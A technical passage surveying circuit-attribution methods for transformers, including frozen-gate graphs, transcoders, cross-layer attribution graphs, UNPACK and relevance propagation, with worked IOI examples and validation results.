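Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that interactions should count as findings, as they do in epidemiology, where researchers routinely report when an effect depends on a second variable. One study they cite linked alcohol to a higher risk of a stomach infection in younger people and a lower risk in older people, so an average over the two groups would have been misleading for both. Similarly, a head with a noising effect of 0.29 and a denoising effect of 2.58 has no single importance that a better method could find.

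This case is convincing for IOI, where the sign of the interaction largely follows the published roles of the heads, but it is weaker for interpreting circuits in general. INT is positive for both the induction heads, which help the task, and the negative name movers, which hurt it. It is negative for three backup heads that hardly respond to the loss of the name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the groups of heads in IOI are unusually distinct and that other circuits may lack such groups.

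Measuring the interaction between each component and its bypass takes only one noising and one denoising patch per component, or 288 patched runs for the heads of GPT-2 small on each prompt pair. Measuring every pair of heads would take 10,296 further runs.

A rougher check, which takes almost no extra compute, is to compare path scores computed in both runs. The difference between them includes both interaction and the component's own curvature. In the bent network, A scores 4.5 with the gradient from the corrupted run and 6 with the gradient from the clean run. Only 0.375 of the 1.5 gap is interaction, and the remaining 1.125 comes from the curvature of B along A's own change. A large gap is therefore a reason to run the two exact patches, but a small gap is less informative because the two terms can have opposite signs and cancel.

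## Graphs that hold the nonlinear parts fixed

A path score goes wrong when a nonlinear part of the model responds to a change differently than its slope predicts. Another family of methods avoids this by making no prediction about changes. These methods record each attention pattern, normalisation factor and activation gate during one run and hold them at those values. With these values fixed, the model only multiplies by constants and adds, so the output splits exactly into contributions from the components.

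A head with a frozen attention pattern sums values with fixed weights, and normalisation with a frozen factor divides by a constant. Activation functions must first be written as a gate times the input. ReLU's gate is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. GELU's gate is Φ(x), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input x increases.

The bent network from earlier has A = 3e, B = x²/16 with x = e + A, and Y = e + A + B. In the clean run, e is 2, A is 6, x is 8 and B is 4. We can write B as (x/16) · x and freeze the gate x/16 at 0.5. The embedding then contributes 1 of B's 4, and A contributes the other 3. With the gate frozen, the four routes from e to Y contribute 2, 6, 1 and 3, which add up to the true output, 12. The method needs no corrupted run because it divides up whole activations instead of differences.

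With the gate frozen, A's contribution of 3 describes how the clean run produced B, but it doesn't predict how B would change if A changed. Setting A to zero lowers B by 3.75 rather than 3, because the gate shrinks along with the input. Replacing A with its corrupted value of 3 lowers B by 2.44, while the frozen gate predicts 1.5.

### When a gate flips

The difference between contribution and effect is largest when an intervention switches a gate on or off. Suppose a ReLU neuron takes the sum of two components, a and b, as input, and its output feeds directly into the metric.

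| Values in the run | Frozen contributions of a and b | Intervention | Output with frozen gate | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = −1 | 3 and −1 | Remove b | 3 | 3 |
| a = 3, b = −1 | 3 and −1 | Remove a | −1 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = −3 | 0 and 0 | Remove b | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the gate stays open and the frozen edge predicts the result exactly. Removing *a* instead closes the gate. The frozen graph then predicts an output of −1, which a ReLU can't produce, and the edge from *b* no longer contributes anything to the output.

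In the last row, b alone keeps the neuron inactive, yet b's contribution is zero. A researcher who ranks edges by contribution would discard b's edge first. The same can happen to the backup heads described earlier.

### Transcoders

Freezing every neuron's gate gives an exact graph, but not a readable one. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept is often spread over many neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* therefore replaces each MLP with a wider one, called a transcoder, in which only a few units are active at a time. These units are called features:

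z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input and z holds the feature activations. Training penalises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus the sum of the activations, which keeps most features at zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it writes to the stream.

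A feature in one layer can influence a feature in a later layer at the same token position through the residual stream alone. With the normalisation factor frozen, the edge is

edge (i → j) = zᵢ × (decoderᵢ · encoderⱼ)

If feature i has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.4, the edge adds 0.8 to the input of feature j. On another prompt the activation may be 5 and the edge 2, but the dot product stays the same, and it can be computed from the weights without running the model. A gradient through an ordinary MLP doesn't split into an activation and a fixed weight like this, because the MLP's slopes change from prompt to prompt.

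Information passes between two positions through an attention head. An edge between them is the head's attention weight multiplied by the dot product of two vectors: the residual stream at the earlier position, and the later feature's encoder vector carried back through the head's value and output matrices. The attention weight is taken from the run and treated as a constant.

Researchers can identify a feature from the fixed part of an edge before looking at any examples. Taking the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token embedding gives a list of the tokens that would activate it most directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

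In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, human judges found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. Transcoder features therefore seem no harder to interpret, although 50 of each is a small sample.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses similar edges to trace how image models recognise abstract concepts, such as "angry" from an icon with a flame. It keeps only positive edges, so its graphs leave out features that count against the answer.

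### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended transcoder circuits to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

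A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the graph because each feature can write to several layers. With a separate transcoder per layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The CLT replaced the chain with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the concept step by step, the graph omits those steps.

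Ameisen and colleagues build a graph for one prompt as follows:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and normalisation factors.
2. Replace each MLP with the CLT's reconstruction of its output. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the true output and the reconstruction.
3. Make a node for each token embedding, active feature, error term and likely output token.
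4. For each feature or output token t, send a gradient back from its input. Stop this gradient at all MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors, so that it passes only through residual connections and the value routes of attention heads.
5. Multiply each earlier node's activation by the dot product of what it writes with this gradient.

For a CLT feature s, which writes a different decoder vector d at each layer ℓ, step 5 gives

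edge (s → t) = aₛ Σ_ℓ dₛ,ℓ · g_t,ℓ

The sum covers the layers from s up to the one just before t, where aₛ is the activation of s and g_t,ℓ is the gradient from step 4 at layer ℓ and the position of s. The sum has the same form as a path score, but it uses a whole activation instead of a difference between runs, and its gradient is computed with the nonlinear parts held constant. The edges into a feature, including those from error nodes, add up exactly to its input. The feature then applies its own threshold, which is the only nonlinear step left.

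#### How much the graph explains

The error terms make the modified model reproduce every activation and logit on its prompt. This match is guaranteed however poor the CLT is, so it is not evidence that the features describe the real mechanism. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph does not explain any influence that starts at one.

Ameisen and colleagues measure this with an influence score. They take the absolute values of the edges and rescale those into each node so that they sum to 1. With M for the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other over paths of all lengths is

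M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to token embeddings rather than error nodes. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 0.37 for separate transcoders of the same total size. The graphs are too large to read in full, so researchers remove the less influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the explained behaviour by 20%.

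A harder test drops the error terms and lets attention run normally. In this test, the version of the 18-layer model with the largest CLT predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text may be higher. The CLT's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% in this model and 21.7% in Haiku, and these errors build up across layers.

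The prompt-independent part of the edges is also of limited use alone. Many of the largest dot products connect features with no clear relation, because two features that never activate together can still have overlapping vectors. Weighting each dot product by how strongly the two features activate together gives connections that are easier to interpret.

#### Perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues test whether the original model uses the mechanisms in a graph by changing features in that model and comparing the results with the graph. One graph describes how Haiku adds 36 and 59. It contains a pathway for the final digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When they set the features for a final 6 to the negative of their normal values, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. When they did the same to the features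 for a final 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2 and the expected answer was therefore 92. The graph was more accurate about which part of the answer would change than about its new value.

Across a broader set of feature pairs, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the relative effect that ablating the first had on the second. This supports using the graphs to choose experiments.

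A further test applied the same perturbation to the original model and to the error-corrected one with frozen parts. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) would have the same error, so at this point the changes seem to differ mainly in direction. Over more layers, the direction gradually became less accurate and the size of the changes could become badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are the cause, since nothing in the frozen model rescales a residual stream vector that has grown too long.

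The case studies leave some of the graph's assumptions untested. For each group of features, the experimenters chose the range of layers in which the perturbation suppressed the answer most, which made a visible effect more likely. They also kept the attention patterns at their unperturbed values. Perturbations therefore couldn't redirect attention as they might in the ordinary model, so these experiments can't show which effects the graph omits by freezing attention.

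### What frozen attention leaves out

A frozen attention pattern shows where a head took information from but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this limitation with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost none from "National". They suspect that "National" matters mainly by influencing attention patterns.

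In IOI, the omission would remove a central part of the circuit. The S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, which have no effect if the attention pattern is frozen. Suppose a name mover gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9 and "John" a weight of 0.1, and that attending only to "Mary" would add 4 to the logit difference while attending only to "John" would subtract 4. With the pattern frozen, the two names contribute 3.6 and −0.4, for a total of 3.2. If the weights would be equal without the S-inhibition signal, removing it would bring the total to zero. The S-inhibition heads are then responsible for the whole 3.2, but their edge into the query gets an attribution of zero.

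Attention scores can be split up separately, before the softmax. With normalisation frozen, the query and the key are both linear in the stream. If the writers at the query's position contribute uᵢ and those at the key's position contribute wⱼ, then apart from bias terms

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ W_Q) · (wⱼ W_K) / √d

where d is the length of the query vector. Each term belongs to a pair, one part from each position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*, use learned features as the parts, so that a head's score becomes a sum over pairs of features.

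*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the query and key matrices instead of the stream. It expresses each weight matrix of a small language model as a sum of subcomponents, simple matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matches two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mostly to "there". These pairs make the model attend from the verb to the word before it in phrases such as "it is" and "there seems".

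The query subcomponent is often just as active after "she" or "they", but it usually doesn't affect the output there because no earlier key matches it. Its activation alone would therefore be a poor measure of its importance.

Splitting the attention score into a sum of terms does not explain the softmax. Raising all of a query's scores by the same amount leaves its attention weights unchanged, and the effect of raising one score depends on the others. A large term in the sum may therefore have no effect on the head's attention weights.

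### Following credit through queries and keys

*Every Component Is a Lookup* includes queries and keys in its frozen graph. Its method, UNPACK, needs one forward pass and no gradients, training or corrupted prompt. It rests on two assumptions about transformers:

- The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so the scores that a component computes from it can be divided among the components that wrote it.
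- Attention heads and MLPs share the form φ(S)U, in which scores S pass through a nonlinear function φ to give weights on a set of values U. In a head, the weights are the attention pattern and there is one value per earlier position. In an MLP, the weights are the neuron activations and each neuron's value is the vector it writes.

UNPACK freezes φ(S) and passes credit back from the output. Each head first divides its credit among the positions it read. The credit at each position then goes to the components that built the query, the key and the value, a third each. This equal split is a convention, because the frozen run doesn't determine how much of a product belongs to each factor. A head that attends to the previous token regardless of content would still pass a third of its credit to the components that built its query.

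#### Edge strengths and ablation

Before passing credit, UNPACK measures how strongly each component affects the scores of later ones. For attention, it uses the standard deviation of the component's contribution across key positions, because only differences between attention scores affect the softmax. For an MLP, it uses the length of the component's contribution to the neurons' inputs.

To test these edge strengths, the researchers removed a component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and recorded the increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The table gives rank correlations between edge strength and this increase, computed within each layer and then averaged.

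| Model | Input to attention | Input to MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The correlations stay high over a forty-fold range of model sizes. But they are based on about five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores, which makes a high rank correlation easier to get. A component that writes a long vector will tend to score highly and to do damage when removed, so some of the agreement may reflect vector length alone. The scores are computed before the credit rules apply, so the test doesn't validate the split into equal thirds.

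#### The IOI routes

On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, UNPACK started from the receiving heads in the published circuit and ranked the earlier heads by their credit. The table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head from the expected group.

| Edge in the published circuit | Rank without layer 0 | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads → name movers' queries | 1 | 3 |
| Duplicate token heads → S-inhibition values | 1 | 1 |
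| Induction heads → S-inhibition values | 2 | 5 |
| Previous token heads → induction heads' keys | 3 | 7 |

The method also separated the name movers' inputs correctly. S-inhibition heads ranked first for their queries but only tenth for their keys.

The results are less clear when layer 0 is included. Heads in that layer received much more credit than most of the circuit. For the name movers, head 0.8 received 13.3% of the credit, while S-inhibition head 8.6 received 1.5%. Duplicate token heads still rank first, but only because two of them, 0.1 and 0.10, are in layer 0.

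The researchers then ran control prompts with three different names, so no name repeats and the task is absent. Head 0.8's share barely changed, at 13.6%, while head 8.6's fell to 0.6%. For the S-inhibition heads, the share of duplicate token head 3.0 fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, while head 0.11's went from 13.9% to 14.4%. The paper compares the layer-0 heads to a bias term, which contributes to every prompt whether or not the task is present.

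This credit may be correct, since later layers may build on what layer 0 writes, and deleting that output could damage the model badly. But the credit doesn't explain why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John". A path score automatically removes such a constant contribution. UNPACK can compute contributions without a corrupted prompt, but finding the ones that belong to the task still requires one.

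The researchers had no matched control for the year-completion task. The groups of components named in the published circuit had median ranks between 4 and 10 among all components. These improved to between 2 and 3.5 when the researchers manually excluded layer-0 components and the embedding. The exclusion was reasonable after the IOI result, but it would hide any real mechanism in layer 0.

### Relevance rules

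Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older family of methods that pass credit backwards while keeping the total constant. The methods differ in which nonlinear steps they hold fixed. For transformers, a variant called CP-LRP holds the attention pattern fixed. Another variant, AttnLRP, instead passes credit through the softmax and splits credit between the attention weight and the value wherever the model multiplies them.

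The choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP changes the results on IOI. *Every Component Is a Lookup* measured how much credit the second "John" receives for the answer "John", which the circuit should suppress. Its share of the prompt's total positive credit was 26% under CP-LRP and 2% under AttnLRP. When the name in that position didn't repeat an earlier one, its share for predicting itself was 74% under CP-LRP and 55% under AttnLRP. CP-LRP therefore captures much of the suppression, probably because the name movers attend less to "John" and the frozen pattern already includes this reduction. There is no ground truth for these shares, so they don't establish which rule is better.

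A common test of such methods sets token embeddings to zero, once starting with the most credited tokens and once with the least, and tracks the answer's probability. A good method should produce a large gap between the two probability curves. On 300 sentences, the gap was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.049 for CP-LRP. Information flow routes reached 0.084, although its scores don't depend on which answer is being explained. A method can evidently do well on this test by finding tokens that matter to the prediction in general, so the test does little to check an explanation of one particular answer.

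*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes relevance patching (RelP) as multiplying the activation difference between a clean and a corrupted run by an LRP signal, where attribution patching uses a gradient. Both methods need only one backward pass.

Relevance rules typically treat an activation function as a fixed multiplier equal to its output divided by its input, whereas a gradient uses its slope. For GELU, this multiplier is Φ(x), so the rule holds the gate fixed. When the model multiplies two quantities from the stream, as in a gated MLP, the half rule described earlier divides the credit between them.

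Frozen multipliers avoid some odd gradients, but they can't predict the effect of flipping a gate. In the earlier GELU example, the output rises by 1.96 when the input goes from −3 to 2, and falls by the same amount when it goes back. The frozen gate predicts a rise of only 0.007 and a fall of 4.9. These errors are about as large as those from using the slopes.

Li and Subramani compared RelP with EAP-IG on six tasks and five models. The two methods' component scores on the same example had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. Of the heads and MLPs in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% were in both. By the same measure, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

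RelP's circuits were somewhat more task-specific than EAP-IG's. With RelP, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With EAP-IG, the difference was 0.7 points. Both gaps are small, and the methods differ in more than how they treat nonlinear steps, since EAP-IG also averages over several points between the prompts.

*Dual Path Attribution*, by Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, applies a frozen linear model to transformers with SwiGLU layers, a common type of gated MLP. These layers multiply two factors, so a linear method has to hold one constant or divide the credit between both. Dual Path Attribution splits the computation into separate pathways and linearises each one. It then carries the unembedding vector of a chosen token backwards along them, producing a vector at each point in the stream that is used to score what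 a component writes there. This takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of components, and needs no corrupted prompt. Jantsch and colleagues report better faithfulness than existing methods on standard benchmarks. Since the method scores contributions in a single run, the layer-0 result for UNPACK is a reason to compare its scores with those on a control prompt.

### Stopping gradients without freezing

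Attribution graphs stop gradients at nonlinear steps to make the model linear. The same operation has another use, which is to separate direct effects from indirect ones. Bushnaq and colleagues use it this way for the subcomponents of their 67-million-parameter, four-layer model. The attribution from a source s to a target t is

attribution (s → t) = (∂a_t/∂a_s)* · a_s · g_s

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the two subcomponents, and g_s estimates, from 0 to 1, whether the source is needed on this prompt. The asterisk means that the gradient stops at every other subcomponent, which excludes any effect that passes through one of them, much as Nanda's private copy of the stream does for an end node.

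The gradient still passes through the softmax and the neurons' activation functions, using their slopes in that run. These attributions aren't exactly linear contributions, and they share the weaknesses of path scores, including the underestimates from a saturated softmax. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that an attribution graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output, because an edge gives the strength of an influence but not the function that produces it.

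Their decomposition provides a stricter way to test which nodes belong in a graph. A standard test removes everything outside the graph at once, while theirs also uses an optimiser to search for the partial removals that do the most damage. If the parts outside the graph are irrelevant, no combination of removals should do any damage.

On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives the closing ">" a probability of 0.547. A graph with 14 subcomponents still predicted ">" under the standard test, which removes everything outside the graph, but failed completely under the adversarial test. Removing a larger graph's layer-1 attention outputs from the full model cut the probability from 0.547 to 0.015, and under the adversarial test it fell to 0.021. The standard test missed this effect, since the probability stayed near 1 when the same outputs were removed.

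Even graphs selected with the adversarial test were incomplete. For "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Keeping only a graph of 150 subcomponents raised this to 1.000, which suggests that the graph leaves out parts that lower the probability of "her". Under adversarial removals, the probability was 0.443. The decomposition itself has a similar limit. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search but 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts changes the output drastically.
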